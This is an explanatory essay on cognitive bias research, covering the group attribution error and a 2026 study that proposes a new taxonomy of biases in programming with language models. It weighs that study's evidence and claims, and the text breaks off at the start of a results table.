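# Group attribution and other biases of people who work with language models, and whether bias taxonomies need extending

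## Cognitive biases, the lists made of them, and the group attribution error

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of human judgment from a stated standard, such as logic, probability or accuracy. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman introduced the term in the early 1970s, and researchers in medicine, management and software development have since looked for biases in their own fields. Some have recently studied people who work with language models, AI systems that produce text and computer code on request. In a 2026 study of programmers, researchers argued that this work involves types of bias that earlier lists miss, and gave group attribution bias as their example. Whether they are right depends partly on what the earlier lists contain and how researchers compiled them, and partly on what psychologists already knew about group attribution, which they have studied since 1980.

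An error has to be systematic to count as a bias. Someone who guesses the weights of a hundred parcels is imprecise if the errors cancel out, but biased if nearly every guess is a tenth too low. A scale can settle what a parcel weighs, but most of the judgments that psychologists study have no such check, so a claim of bias is only as good as the standard behind it. *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (Mohanani, Salman and colleagues, 2017) defines cognitive biases as "systematic deviations from optimal reasoning", which is reasonable but leaves the difficulty of deciding what counts as optimal.

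Sometimes probability theory supplies the standard. *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning* (Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues, 1983) describes a problem that Kahneman and Tversky set in 1972. One hospital has 15 births a day and another has 45, and people are asked which has more days on which at least 60% of the babies are boys. Most people answered that the two would have the same number, and the rest divided about evenly between the hospitals. The right answer is the smaller hospital, because lopsided percentages become rarer as a sample grows. If each birth is as likely to be a boy as a girl, the chance of nine or more boys among 15 is about 30%, while the chance of 27 or more among 45 is about 12%.

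Critics denied that such results reveal bad reasoning. Some argued that the researchers had the wrong rules of inference, others that artificial laboratory problems had misled the subjects, and others that people were sensibly using shortcuts to save effort. Nisbett and colleagues answered with a thought experiment. A grandparent who says "I can't understand it" about having nine grandchildren, all boys, sounds reasonable. The same remark about three grandchildren sounds odd, because three boys in a row could easily be chance. Anyone who hears the difference is already using the law of large numbers, without training or prompting. This does not prove every claim of bias right, but it makes it hard to dismiss statistics as a foreign standard that researchers impose on ordinary people.

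Nisbett and colleagues' standard for generalising from cases is that confidence should rise with the number of cases, and should be higher when the sample is unbiased and when the things in question vary little. The last condition is easy to overlook. A chemist can learn the melting point of pure tin from one measurement, because samples of pure tin hardly differ in this respect. Belgians differ much more in their political views, so an interview with one of them is weak evidence about the rest. Generalising from a single case is therefore not an error in itself, but it becomes one when the group varies and the person reasons as if it did not.

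### The general catalogue and the field taxonomies

Mohanani and colleagues report that researchers in psychology, sociology and management have identified over 200 biases, and that no definitive index exists. This open-ended collection, the general catalogue, grows whenever somebody names a new effect, and it contains near-duplicates because writers often give different names to the same effect.

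A field taxonomy is a selection of biases from that catalogue, grouped for one kind of work. It reflects decisions about which biases to include and which belong together. Software engineering has two such taxonomies that matter here.

Mohanani and colleagues built their list by searching five databases for papers on software that used the phrase "cognitive bias". The search returned 826 records. After screening these and following up references, they had 65 articles published between 1990 and 2016, in which they counted 37 biases. The count depends on their decision to merge obvious synonyms, such as "optimism bias" and "over-optimism bias", and to keep closely related biases apart. They sorted the 37 into eight categories taken from an earlier review of information systems research by Fleischmann and colleagues.

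| Category | What goes wrong | Example | Biases | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest | Preferences or sympathies distort reasoning | Confirmation bias: attending to what agrees with one's beliefs | 5 | 30 |
| Stability | People keep to the familiar despite better information | Anchoring: staying too close to a starting value | 5 | 29 |
| Action-oriented | People decide before considering what is relevant | Optimism bias: estimates that are too hopeful | 7 | 22 |
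| Pattern recognition | Familiar information gets too much attention | Availability bias: overrating what comes easily to mind | 4 | 19 |
| Perception | New information gets a slanted reading | Framing effect: answering the same problem differently when its wording changes | 7 | 9 |
| Memory | Recall is faulty | Hindsight bias: thinking an outcome was predictable all along | 2 | 6 |
| Decision | People misjudge costs, rewards or odds | Sunk cost bias: investing more because one has already invested | 4 | 3 |
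| Social | Attitudes to other people distort judgment | Bandwagon effect: going along with the crowd | 1 | 2 |
| Outside the eight | | Representativeness: judging probability by resemblance | 2 | 9 |

The numbers of studies add up to more than 65 because some articles cover several categories. The classification is rather loose. Two of the researchers assigned the biases to categories independently and agreed only 55% of the time, which they call mediocre, and they doubt that the categories are mutually exclusive. Two already known biases fit none of the eight categories, so finding another bias with no obvious place in them is, alone, only weak evidence of a new kind of bias.

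The social row of the table has the fewest entries, with one bias and two studies, and no attribution error appears among the 37 biases. Mohanani and colleagues compared their list with one from information systems and found 18 biases that their software papers had not covered, including "attribution error" and "stereotype bias". They searched the databases again for all 18 by name and found one new study. Biases are therefore missing from this taxonomy because software researchers had hardly studied them by 2016, although these 18 were already on a published list in information systems.

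Chattopadhyay and colleagues went to the workplace instead. For their 2020 field study, which *Automatic Bias Detection in Source Code Review* (2025) summarises, they watched ten developers at a startup for an hour each during ordinary work, and then interviewed 16 developers to check what they had seen and ask how often it happened. They grouped the biases into ten categories:

- preconceptions
- ownership
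- fixation
- resort to default
- optimism
- convenience
- subconscious action
- blissful ignorance
- superficial selection
- memory bias

These ten labels describe what developers do while coding more closely than the eight in the older scheme do. None of them is about judging groups, which is unsurprising in a study of individual developers.

The field study also shows how much the results depend on the standard chosen for judging decisions. An observer watching a developer usually cannot tell what the best next step would have been, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues looked at reversed actions, the steps that a developer later undid, redid or discarded. They found biases in 70.07% of them. Reversal is a practical but imperfect sign of a poor decision, because developers also discard things they were right to try and keep bad decisions that nobody has noticed yet. The percentage also cannot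 show by itself that biases lead to reversals. It has to be compared with the share of biased actions among those that developers kept.

### From one member to the whole group

The group attribution error has two forms. In one, a person infers what a whole group is like from a single member. In the other, a person infers what a group's members think from a group decision. Some papers, including some on language models, call it group attribution bias.

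Ruth Hamill, Timothy Wilson and Richard Nisbett studied how people generalise from one member to a group in *Insensitivity to Sample Bias* (1980). Their participants read an unflattering case study of one welfare recipient. Half also got statistics showing that this person had been on welfare for about the usual time, and the other half got statistics showing that the stay was far longer than normal, which made the case atypical. All of them then answered questions about welfare recipients in general. According to the summary in Macmillan's *The Persuasive Power of Anecdotes*, the story made attitudes more negative in both groups, and the statistics made little or no difference.

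A single member of a group is weak evidence about the whole group, even when drawn at random. Suppose that a share *p* of the group has some trait, and that someone estimates *p* from *n* randomly drawn members. The standard error of the estimate, its typical distance from the truth, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If half the group has the trait, the standard error is 5 percentage points with a hundred members and 50 points with one. A person whom a writer picked for a striking story is not a random draw, and the readers with the "atypical" statistics had been given numbers showing this.

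The readers' response can still be partly defended. The statistics concerned time on welfare, while the story also conveyed much about the person's character and conduct. Someone can be unusual in how long they stay on welfare and ordinary in other ways, so a reader might reasonably keep part of the impression. The researchers also measured attitudes, and it is less clear what accuracy means for an attitude than for an estimate. But comparing the two halves of the sample avoids most of these problems. An unflattering case deserves less weight when it is known to be unrepresentative, and the participants gave it roughly the same weight in both conditions. That similarity is the evidence of bias, since the story's influence alone would not have been enough to show it.

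### From the group's decision to its members

Scott Allison and David Messick named the error in *The Group Attribution Error* (1985), which deals with inferring members' preferences from a group's decision. They presented participants with public decisions at national, state and local level, made by a single leader without a vote, by a popular vote in which over 90% of the population took part, or by one in which about half did. A vote by nearly everyone is good evidence of what people want, a vote by half of them is weaker evidence, and a leader's decree is no evidence. Yet in all three versions, participants took the decision as a sign of what the members wanted.

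Allison and Messick also devised a more tightly controlled test, which became the usual design. *Threat and the Group Attribution Error* (Corneille, Yzerbyt and colleagues, 2001) describes how it works. Every participant reads that 57% of a group's members voted for a proposal. Some are told that it needed 50% support and passed, others that it needed 67% and failed. Participants then estimate the attitude of a typical member, and they generally rate that member as more favourable when the proposal passed. But support was 57% in both cases, so the outcome depended only on the rule and gave participants no further information about what anybody in the group thinks.

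This is a very clean test of bias because the experimenters do not need to know the typical member's true attitude. Without bias, the two sets of answers should be equal, so the gap between them measures the error. However, a participant might assume that groups require a two-thirds majority on matters that already divide them, and so take the rule as a sign of lukewarm support.

Results from Corneille and colleagues are evidence against that reading. They gave students at a Belgian university a story about the local section of the Front National, a far-right French party whose values clashed with the students' own. Its members had supposedly voted on spending a town's surplus on night security patrols, with 57% in favour. In half of the stories, 40% of the town backed the party and the vote would probably affect everyone. In the other half, only 4% backed it and the vote would probably change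 nothing. Students who read about the powerful section rated the typical member's support for the patrols, on a scale from 1 to 9, at 7.18 when the proposal had passed and 5.34 when it had failed. For the weak section, the ratings were 6.12 and 5.93, a difference well within chance. The voting rules were the same for both sections, so if students had been drawing a sensible inference from the rule, the effect should have appeared in both.

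Earlier experiments by Allison, Leila Worth, Diane Mackie and others had found some limits to the error. It is stronger when the group seems unlike one's own, uniform or hostile. It tends to disappear for one's own group, whose decisions people readily explain by its voting rules and other constraints. The Belgian experiment only partly fits these findings. The Front National was an opposing group in both versions of the story, but the error appeared only where the party had power, so opposition alone was not enough to produce it. The experiment also fits poorly with a 1990 study in which Allison and colleagues found a strong error when the issue mattered little to the participants personally and none when it mattered much. Corneille and colleagues suggest that a personal stake in the outcome makes people more careful, while a threat to their values makes them less so. They call this speculative,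 and with 16 students in each of the four conditions, it would be unwise to rely on it heavily.

### Neighbouring errors

Several other biases are easily confused with the group attribution error. The best known is the fundamental attribution error, which is about individuals. Gilbert and Malone (1995), in *The Correspondence Bias*, use that name for it and describe it as the tendency to infer a person's lasting dispositions from behaviour that the situation can fully explain. Nisbett and colleagues recount a study whose subjects read about an experiment in which people overheard what seemed to be an epileptic seizure in a nearby room. When one of these people never went to help, subjects blamed that person's personality, and they did so just as much when they knew that most of the others had been equally unhelpful. In the voting experiments, people make the same kind of mistake about a group,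 attributing an outcome to the group's attitudes when a rule explains it. The mistake in the welfare experiment is different because it lies in generalizing from one person to many, which would be wrong even if the reader had understood the one person perfectly.

Thomas Pettigrew proposed the ultimate attribution error in 1979. People who make this error attribute the bad acts of another group's members to character and their good acts to luck, circumstances or special effort, and they do the reverse for their own group. A 1990 review of 19 studies found only limited support for it. It differs most clearly from the group attribution error when a member of another group does something admirable. In Pettigrew's account, the observer treats this person as an exception and keeps a low opinion of the group. Someone who commits the group attribution error would think better of the whole group.

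A stereotype is a standing belief about a group, whereas the group attribution error is a step of inference. The step can produce the belief: according to *Towards Countering Essentialism through Social Bias Reasoning* (2023), many negative stereotypes ascribe a dangerous or harmful quality to an entire group because of what a few individuals did. But people also pick up stereotypes from hearsay, without having met or read about a single member. And a stereotype can start from a real difference that people then exaggerate. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) uses a formal version of this idea, in which a trait is representative of a group when the ratio

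P(trait | group) / P(trait | comparison group)

is high. Suppose that 5% of the people in one town keep bees and 0.5% of those in the next town do. The ratio is ten, so beekeeping is highly representative of the first town, although 95% of its inhabitants keep no bees. People who go by the ratio will overestimate the number of beekeepers, and they need no vivid individual case to do so.

Outgroup homogeneity is the tendency to see the members of a group one does not belong to as more alike than they are. Researchers can measure it separately. Corneille and colleagues asked their students how far the party's members shared a position, and the answers averaged 5.4 for the powerful section and 4.4 for the weak one. Students might have derived this answer from the one about the typical member, or the reverse, because the two questions came one after the other, so the researchers separated the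 main questions in a second study. Across the two studies, threat raised both the perceived agreement within the group and its perceived extremity.

The two errors can also reinforce each other, which makes it harder to tell which one a person has made. By the standard for sound generalisation, one case is good evidence about a uniform group, so someone who wrongly believes that a group is uniform may reason soundly from one member to the rest and still be wrong. Someone else may know that the group is mixed, generalise anyway, and reach the same wrong conclusion. To distinguish the two, a researcher has to ask people how varied they think the group is, as well as what they conclude about it. The classic experiments on the group attribution error mostly did not do this.

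### Whose bias

All of the research described so far is about people. When a language model takes part in the work, "bias" can refer to the model's biases as well as those of the people using it.

It can still describe a person's judgment. If a programmer reads one bad answer and concludes that a whole class of tools is useless, we can compare that inference with the evidence the programmer had.

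The term "bias" can also describe a model's output. *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?* (2024) gives a case where both uses apply. A generic is a sentence such as "ducks lay eggs", which sounds true although male ducks do not lay any. People who accept such a sentence often go on to accept "all ducks lay eggs", and researchers have documented the same pattern in language models. Similar answers do not establish a shared cause, and a remedy that helps a person, such as a course in statistics, has no obvious counterpart for a model. Studies of "bias in language models" are usually about output, and their results do not carry over to the model's users without further evidence.

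The word can also describe what a person and a model produce together. Imagine a model that leaves out a necessary safety check in 10 of every 100 functions it writes, and a programmer who would forget the check in 5 when working alone. The programmer reviews 100 of the model's functions, looks mainly at the code on the screen, and notices 2 of the 10 omissions, so the finished code lacks the check in 8 functions. Testing either one alone would not have predicted that rate, because it depends on how well the programmer spots this omission in somebody else's draft, which is a different skill from remembering the check while writing.

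## The case for a new taxonomy: biases in programming with language models

The case for a new taxonomy starts from a change in programmers' work. Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, argue that language models have shifted programming from mostly producing solutions to mostly evaluating them. A programmer now writes a request, reads the resulting code and decides whether to keep it. The older lists of biases came from studies of people who wrote their own code, so they could easily omit mistakes people make when judging code written by a model. Zhou and colleagues expected the familiar biases to persist and grow stronger, and some new ones to appear.

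Two of the six researchers had also worked on *A Tale from the Trenches* (Chattopadhyay, Nelson and colleagues, 2020), the field study of ten developers at a startup. The new study repeats much of its method, so the two studies allow a rough comparison between programming before language models and programming with them.

### Fourteen programmers, one hour each

The team recruited seven students from one university and seven professionals, all with at least three years' experience and some practice in programming with language models. Each worked on a personal or open-source project for an hour on a video call, thinking aloud while the researchers recorded the screen. One was making a game, another was designing a database, and several were building web pages. The researchers then interviewed each programmer for 15 to 20 minutes about what they had been trying to do. The programmers chose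 their own tools. Ten used ChatGPT, five used GitHub Copilot, which suggests code inside the editor, and a few used others such as Claude or Gemini.

The researchers divided the recordings into actions, each a distinguishable step towards a single goal, such as removing the padding from one text field on a web page. The 2020 study had five kinds of action: reading, editing, navigating, running code and thinking through a change. The new study added four for work with a model: writing a prompt, adopting a suggestion, ignoring a suggestion, and editing with the help of autocompletion. Of the 2,013 actions, 808 involved a language model. Programmers wrote 228 prompts and ignored a suggestion outright only 14 times.

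Two researchers then labelled the actions with any biases they saw in them, and discussed the labels until they agreed. Each label is a judgment about what the programmer was thinking. Pasting in a model's code without reading it may be careless, or it may be a quick, sensible way to test whether the code works, and both look the same on a screen recording. Having programmers think aloud helps to distinguish the two, but people do not say everything they think.

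Programmers in the sessions used chat windows and autocompletion. Many programmers have since started using coding agents, which write and submit changes largely on their own. In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (2026), Awan followed 669 developers as they adopted agents and found no evidence that their productive effort fell afterwards.

### What the older categories left unexplained

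Before proposing a new taxonomy, Zhou and colleagues labelled their 2,013 actions with the ten categories that Chattopadhyay and colleagues had used for 2,084 actions in 2020. The totals are close enough to compare the counts directly. An action can have several labels.

| Older category | Meaning | Actions, 2020 | Actions, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixation | Holding to a first assumption despite new information | 477 | 298 |
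| Convenience | Taking the route that seems quicker or simpler | 245 | 290 |
| Preconceptions | Acting on a ready-made idea of the task | 115 | 152 |
| Ownership | Overvaluing what one has made or already has | 77 | 139 |
| Subconscious action | Relying on tools or outside sources without evaluating them | 76 | 338 |
| Optimism | Deciding too early that a solution is right | 73 | 96 |
| Resort to default | Keeping an option because it is the default | 62 | 0 |
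| Blissful ignorance | Assuming that all is well despite signs that it is not | 44 | 0 |
| Memory bias | Using whatever comes most readily to mind | 43 | 177 |
| Superficial selection | Choosing by appearance | 8 | 10 |

Subconscious action rose from 76 actions to 338 and became the most common category. In 2020 the category covered developers who followed an error message to the wrong file, or assumed that a tool would notify them when a test had finished. Programmers who use a language model can rely on outside sources in this way throughout their work, and the rise is good evidence that the mix of errors has changed. It is weaker evidence that the older list fails to capture the change, because the increase appears in one of that list's existing categories.

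The share of actions with at least one label hardly differed, at 45.7% in 2020 and 47.1% in 2026. The link between bias and reversal did differ, and Zhou and colleagues build their argument on it. It can be set out in five steps:

1. Actions that involved a model were more often biased. Under the older categories, 434 of the 808 (53.7%) carried a label, compared with 515 of the other 1,205 (42.7%).
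2. Programmers also reversed them more often: 238 of the 808 (29.5%), compared with 267 of the other 1,205 (22.2%).
3. If the older categories captured the errors that lead to reversals, programmers should reverse biased actions clearly more often than unbiased ones.
4. They did not. The difference was small enough to be chance.
5. Something that the older categories miss therefore lies behind the reversals, and biases peculiar to work with language models are a likely candidate.

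The fourth step depends on the following figures.

| Share later reversed | 2020 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Biased actions | 759 of 953 (79.6%) | 257 of 949 (27.1%) |
| Other actions | 345 of 1,131 (30.5%) | 248 of 1,064 (23.3%) |

In 2020 the gap between the two rows was 49 percentage points. Reversed and kept actions differed just as much, with 68.8% of the reversed ones biased and only 19.8% of the kept ones. (The 2020 study's figure of 70.07% is the share of developers' time on reversed actions that went to biased ones.) By 2026 the gap had shrunk to less than four points. If bias and reversal were unrelated, a gap at least that large would still appear in about 6% of such samples. Zhou and colleagues ran three such tests and therefore required a figure below 1.6%, but 6% is above even the usual 5% threshold.

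The argument is quite persuasive as a point about usefulness. In 2020, an observer who knew that an action had one of the ten labels could make a good guess at whether the developer would later undo it. By 2026, the same labels were nearly useless for this. A taxonomy with excellent definitions may still be of little help if it can no longer be used to identify the decisions that waste programmers' time.

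The fifth step is the weakest. Zhou and colleagues describe the first four as a paradox, because model-related actions are high in both bias and reversal, yet the two show no significant connection overall. These findings are compatible, since two things can each be associated with a third without being associated with each other. The meaning of reversal may also have changed. Programmers reversed 53% of all actions in the first study and 25% in the second, and someone who can get another version of a function in seconds may discard the first even though asking for it was not a mistake. Missing biases are therefore only one possible explanation for the weak link between bias and reversal.

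Zhou and colleagues write that studies of people working with language models have identified types of bias that prior research had not addressed, and they name one, group attribution bias. They mean the form seen in the welfare experiment, generalizing from one member to the whole group. Their evidence that it occurs in work with models comes from a 2024 paper by Jessica Echterhoff and others, not from their own fourteen programmers. They use it to show that the older lists are missing at least one bias. If so, others may be missing too, and it makes sense to search the whole catalogue of biases instead of adding a single entry.

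The 2020 taxonomy does lack a category for attribution errors. The team started from the 37 biases of Mohanani and colleagues, which include no attribution error, and grouped the 28 they found in their recordings into ten categories. Attribution errors would therefore have been left out however often developers made them.

### From 239 listed biases to fifteen categories

To avoid the same gap, Zhou and colleagues combined those 37 biases with the February 2024 version of Wikipedia's "List of cognitive biases" to get 239. They looked through 40 recent papers from software engineering, psychology and research on explainable AI, and found nothing to add. A cognitive psychologist with eight years' experience also thought the list was complete.

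They then cut it down, mostly by negotiation between the psychologist and one or two of the researchers:

- They removed 8 duplicates, which left 231 entries.
- They dropped 1 entry because its definitions contradicted each other, which left 230.
- They excluded 77 as irrelevant to programming with a model, which left 153. One of these was pareidolia, the tendency to see faces and other familiar shapes in random patterns. Others concerned collaboration between people and, in the team's view, did not carry over to collaboration with an AI system.
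- They set aside 63 as heuristics, logical fallacies or cognitive effects, and kept 90 as biases.

The psychologist and two researchers each sorted the 90 biases separately and then negotiated until they had fifteen categories. Like the 2020 team, they grouped them by their effect on decisions, since several biases can push a programmer towards the same choice.

This search is wide compared with earlier work, and it is the best reason to think the new taxonomy is complete. But all 90 biases were on an existing list before the researchers watched anybody program, so the method could produce a better selection for this field but could not discover an unknown bias. A bias could also stay in the taxonomy without anyone having seen it happen, because the team judged relevance partly from examples that one researcher made up.

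The table lists the fifteen categories in order of frequency. The counts cover actions that involved a language model. The last column shows whether more than half of the 22 developers in a later survey thought the bias occurs "often" or "always".

| Category | Meaning | Actions | Reversed | Over half said often or always |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant Gratification | Preferring what pays off at once, even if it causes errors later | 156 | 46 | Yes |
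| Suggester Preference | Preferring advice from an automated or more systematic source without evidence that it is better | 102 | 22 | No |
| Familiarity Preference | Keeping to known tools and approaches even when they work less well | 89 | 25 | No |
| Memory Bias | Acting on what is most recent or easiest to recall | 80 | 26 | No |
| Belief Confirmation | Choosing options or reading information to suit prior beliefs | 77 | 26 | Yes |
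| Fixation | Building on a first assumption despite contrary evidence or a changed task | 76 | 33 | Yes |
| Optimism/Pessimism | Over- or underestimating one's abilities, a new technology or the chance of success | 41 | 15 | Yes |
| Self-preference | Preferring one's own work or judgment when something better is available | 31 | 12 | Yes |
| Humanization | Treating a tool as if it had human traits, emotions or intentions | 14 | 3 | No |
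| Risk Avoidance | Choosing certainty over the best result | 12 | 2 | No |
| Narrative Preference | Attending to one side of a matter and ignoring the others | 6 | 2 | No |
| Generalization | Ascribing a group's features to an individual or an individual's to the group, and deciding accordingly | 5 | 2 | Yes |
| Comparison | Judging an option differently beside others than alone | 3 | 0 | No |
| Resort to Default | Keeping the default without looking for alternatives | 0 | | Yes |
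| Conspiracy | Seeing a meaningful connection where there is none | 0 | | Yes |

The researchers found at least one bias with these categories in 983 of 2,013 actions (48.8%) and in 456 of the 808 that involved a model (56.4%). The abstract gives 56.4% as the share of biased actions that involved a model, but by the counts in the results it is the share of model-related actions that were biased. The researchers had found 949 and 434 biased actions with the older categories, so the new ones add only a few. The entries in the table add up to 692 because many actions have more than one label.

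Some categories occur much more often than others. Instant Gratification accounts for 19.3% of model-related actions and appeared in 13 of the 14 programmers. The last five categories in the table together account for 14 actions.

Some of the labels also fit poorly with the idea of a bias as an error of judgment. The team's Humanization category includes programmers who wrote "please" or "thank you" to a model. But politeness may come from habit, and a person can be polite to a machine without believing anything false about it. A better example in that category is a programmer who expected a model to infer an intention that the prompt did not contain.

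### Four categories in practice

One student copied some CSS, the code that controls how a web page looks, from ChatGPT while saying that he was not sure it would work. It overwrote the page's existing CSS and broke the layout, so he went back to ChatGPT to restore what he had lost. Zhou and colleagues counted the whole sequence among the reversed actions and classified it under Instant Gratification. A minute spent reading the code or saving a copy of the old file would have dealt with his doubt, but pasting gave him an immediate result.

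*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in an experiment with at most 35 participants. Language models sped up the work, but activities that require understanding the code, such as finding bugs, then went more slowly. The developers generally knew that they understood generated code less well, which makes it harder to call their choice a bias. Accepting slower work later for speed now may be reasonable, especially with code that nobody will need to work on again. It becomes a bias if the person gives the later slowdown too little weight, and neither the broken web page nor the experiment shows how much weight would have been right.

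Suggester Preference covers excessive trust in a machine's advice, including automation bias, which is accepting an automated system's suggestion without enough checking. A professional building a dashboard "did not want to deal with HTML" and asked ChatGPT for a complete solution in Python. He pasted it in without reviewing it, and it failed. He then pasted in answers from Phind, another AI assistant, also without reviewing them, until one ran without errors, after seven minutes.

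This is certainly uncritical, but it is harder to call it a poor decision. Seven minutes is a short time to get a working dashboard, and running code is one way to check it. The risk is that code can run without errors and still contain a wrong total or a security hole, which would not lead to a reversal within the hour. Programmers reversed 22 of the 102 actions in this category, a lower share than for model-related actions in general. Zhou and colleagues say that reversals give only a lower bound on the harm. That is fair here, but it also means that most of the harm in this category is still an assumption.

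Fixation has the clearest link to wasted work. A programmer copied code from ChatGPT for reading a file, ran it in an online notebook and got an error. She blamed the notebook and kept rerunning the same code in new cells until she realised that the file path was wrong. Her mistake closely resembles one from 2020, in which a developer repeatedly rewrote function definitions when the only problem was that the programming environment needed a restart. Both programmers stuck with their first guess despite a good deal of evidence against it, and the language model made little difference to how that happened.

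Programmers reversed 33 of the 76 model-related actions with this label (43.4%), compared with 28% of the rest, a statistically significant difference. Of the new categories, only Familiarity Preference is also significantly associated with reversal in the team's results, and its reversal rate of 28% is close to the average. The category that best predicts reversal among model-related actions is therefore in both the old and new taxonomies.

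The Generalization category includes the group attribution error, stereotyping and the tendency to favour one's own group. In its main episode, a participant was disappointed when a language model failed to resolve a bug, and stopped using one for any debugging. By the standard for sound generalisation, one failure would justify this only if a model handled almost all bugs about equally well. Bugs differ enormously in this respect, so the participant did generalise too far from one case.

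It is less obvious that this was a group attribution error. The classic error generalizes from one member of a group to the whole group, whereas this inference went from one task to other tasks. A programmer who saw ChatGPT fail and concluded that language models in general cannot debug would be a much closer match. The professional with the dashboard could have reasoned this way after ChatGPT failed, but he trusted Phind just as readily.

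Only five model-related actions carried the Generalization label. The method probably undercounts this bias, because a programmer who gives up on models for debugging produces no further model-related actions to label. The count also depends on where the team drew the category's boundaries. Another programmer got a faulty answer from ChatGPT early on and later dismissed a correct one, saying that it seemed to be "just providing the same thing again". He too had let an early failure settle his view of later answers, but the team labelled this Belief Confirmation. A third lost confidence after two wrong suggestions, which the team labelled Comparison. Slightly different labelling would have added a few actions to Generalization, but hardly enough to make it one of the common categories.

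### How programmers delegate

The four episodes concern single decisions, but Zhou and colleagues also looked for patterns across whole sessions and found that the mix of biases varied with the kind of work people delegated. Seven of the fourteen people mostly gave the model demanding tasks, such as finding the cause of an error or working through documentation. The other seven did the hard parts themselves and delegated repetitive tasks, such as generating 50 similar database entries.

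Programmers who delegated demanding work showed more optimism and more memory problems. One of them asked for help setting up a website with the React toolkit and received a long list of instructions. He followed the first step but missed the second, which led to errors. Programmers who delegated routine work were more prone to self-preference and fixation. They wanted control and tended to persist with their own approach after it had stopped working.

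This is some of the more interesting evidence for treating work with language models separately. Programmers without a model don't have this choice about what to delegate, so there was no reason for a taxonomy from before 2020 to link that choice to particular errors. But each group had only seven people, and the causation could be reversed, since people who are already optimistic about language models will presumably give them harder work.

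### What other developers recognised

To check the observations, the team wrote fifteen short scenarios, one for each category, and showed them to 22 developers recruited through Prolific, a website that supplies research participants. They asked how often software developers experience each situation and how it affects their work. More than half of the respondents answered "often" or "always" for eight categories, marked in the table. (The number is twelve in the paper's introduction.) More than half also thought that 14 of the 15 categories do harm.

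The answers agree poorly with the recordings. Suggester Preference was the second most common category among the fourteen programmers but is not among the eight. Resort to Default and Conspiracy are among the eight, although neither appeared in the fourteen hours of recordings. Their absence does not prove that they are rare. Developers acted on defaults 62 times in the 2020 study, and a false belief about a hidden connection will show up in an hour of work only if somebody happens to mention it. Zhou and colleagues illustrate Conspiracy with a developer who sees a model make more errors in Java than in Python and concludes that its makers intended this.

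Still, Chattopadhyay and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch in 2020. Of the 16 developers they interviewed, 81% thought that memory bias was frequent, yet it had appeared in only 43 of 2,084 actions. The researchers suggested that people find it hard to tell afterwards how they came to remember something. If so, people's impressions are a doubtful measure of how common any of these biases is.

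The gap is very wide for Generalization, which accounted for five of 808 model-related actions in the recordings, while a majority of respondents think it happens often or always. The length of the recordings may explain part of the gap. A developer can decide in a moment to stop using a tool for some purpose, and the decision can last for months, so respondents with months of experience could have met many cases that an hour's recording would rarely catch. But the question was about software developers in general, and few people have seen more than a handful of colleagues work with a language model. The survey shows that developers find it easy to believe that someone would give up on a model after one failure. The researchers did not ask how many respondents had done so themselves or had watched somebody else do it.

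## The case that these are known biases in a new setting

A skeptic can argue that programming with language models doesn't need a new taxonomy because programmers are making the same mistakes they made with earlier tools. Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to Zhou and colleagues, so this argument has to draw on research into other questions, though much of it can also come from their own paper.

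All 90 biases in the taxonomy came from existing lists. The table that defines the fifteen categories gives a source for every sample bias, and several sources are decades old. The source for illusory correlation, part of the Conspiracy category, is a 1969 study of how people misread diagnostic signs in psychology. The source for the group attribution error is Allison and Messick's 1985 paper. Humanization is the only category whose definition mentions AI, and the other fourteen definitions would have made sense to a programmer in 1990.

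The counts support the same view. Zhou and colleagues also applied the new categories to actions that involved no language model, and counted 527 of these 1,205 actions (43.7%) as biased, compared with 56.4% of the model-related ones. More than half of all the biased actions took place without a model, which is hard to explain if the categories describe errors specific to working with one. The comparison is imperfect because some of the 1,205 actions may have been after-effects of a model's answer, such as running code that a programmer had just pasted in.

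A stronger version of the argument is that a new tool cannot create a bias at all. *Cognitive Biases in Software Development*, a later version of the 2020 field study at a startup, calls cognitive biases "hardwired behaviors". If biases are hardwired, a few years of using chatbots could make old ones appear more often but would be unlikely to produce a new one.

This goes too far, because the general catalogue contains counterexamples. The sample biases in the new taxonomy include the Google effect, the tendency to forget what one can easily look up online, which nobody could have described before there were search engines. Automation bias also depends on the existence of automated systems. Psychologists have added entries after watching people use a new technology, and they may do so again for language models. The defensible claim is that Zhou and colleagues have not found a bias that requires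 a new entry, and that their method could not have found one.

The fact that every bias already had a name is also less impressive because many of the catalogue's entries are loosely defined and some are opposites. A programmer can show optimism bias by expecting too much of a model or pessimism bias by expecting too little. Sticking with an old tool can be attributed to the mere exposure effect, and rushing to a new one to pro-innovation bias. With a list like this, a researcher can find an old name for almost any mistake, including one that is new in some important respect.

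### Which lists lacked the group attribution error

Zhou and colleagues make two different claims about missing biases. In their methods section, they say that earlier work on software development does not account for biases that may emerge when people work with AI. In their results, they write that studies of people and language models have identified types of bias "that prior research has not addressed", with group attribution bias as the example.

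The first claim is correct for this bias, since neither of the two software taxonomies lists it. The second is false if "prior research" includes psychology, where researchers had named the error four decades earlier and had run experiments on it even before that. Zhou and colleagues are more careful in the conference abstract, where they call the "traditional software development biases" inadequate and make no claim about psychology.

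Even in computing, other lists included group attribution bias. *Biases in Data Science Lifecycle* (2020), published two years before ChatGPT, has an entry for it. In the entry's example, two engineers training a program to screen job applications assume that applicants from their own computer science academy are better qualified. By May 2024, a Google glossary for developers listed it among biases that can affect how a system is designed and "how users interact with a system". So the idea that this bias could matter to people using AI had already been published.

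These lists define group attribution bias differently, though. Google's *Fairness*, a page from an online course, defines it as generalising what is true of individuals to their whole group. *Biases in Data Science Lifecycle* describes nearly the reverse, the belief that a person always shares the traits of their group. Both then divide it into in-group bias and out-group homogeneity bias, which psychologists measure separately from the group attribution error. Readers therefore have to check which error the term refers to on a given list, and this matters for the evidence that Zhou and colleagues cite.

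### The study behind the example

Zhou and colleagues say that group attribution bias "has been observed in human interactions with LLM agents". They cite *Cognitive Bias in Decision-Making with LLMs* (Echterhoff, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which tested four language models and had no human participants.

The researchers wrote 13,465 prompts about student admissions to test for several biases. For group attribution, they invented 1,000 student profiles with details such as a major, a university and grades, and wrote a female, a male and a neutral version of each. They then asked the model whether the student was good at math. Only the gender differed, so a model that ignored it should have given the same answers for women and men.

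| Model | Women called good at math | Men called good at math | Gap (women minus men) |
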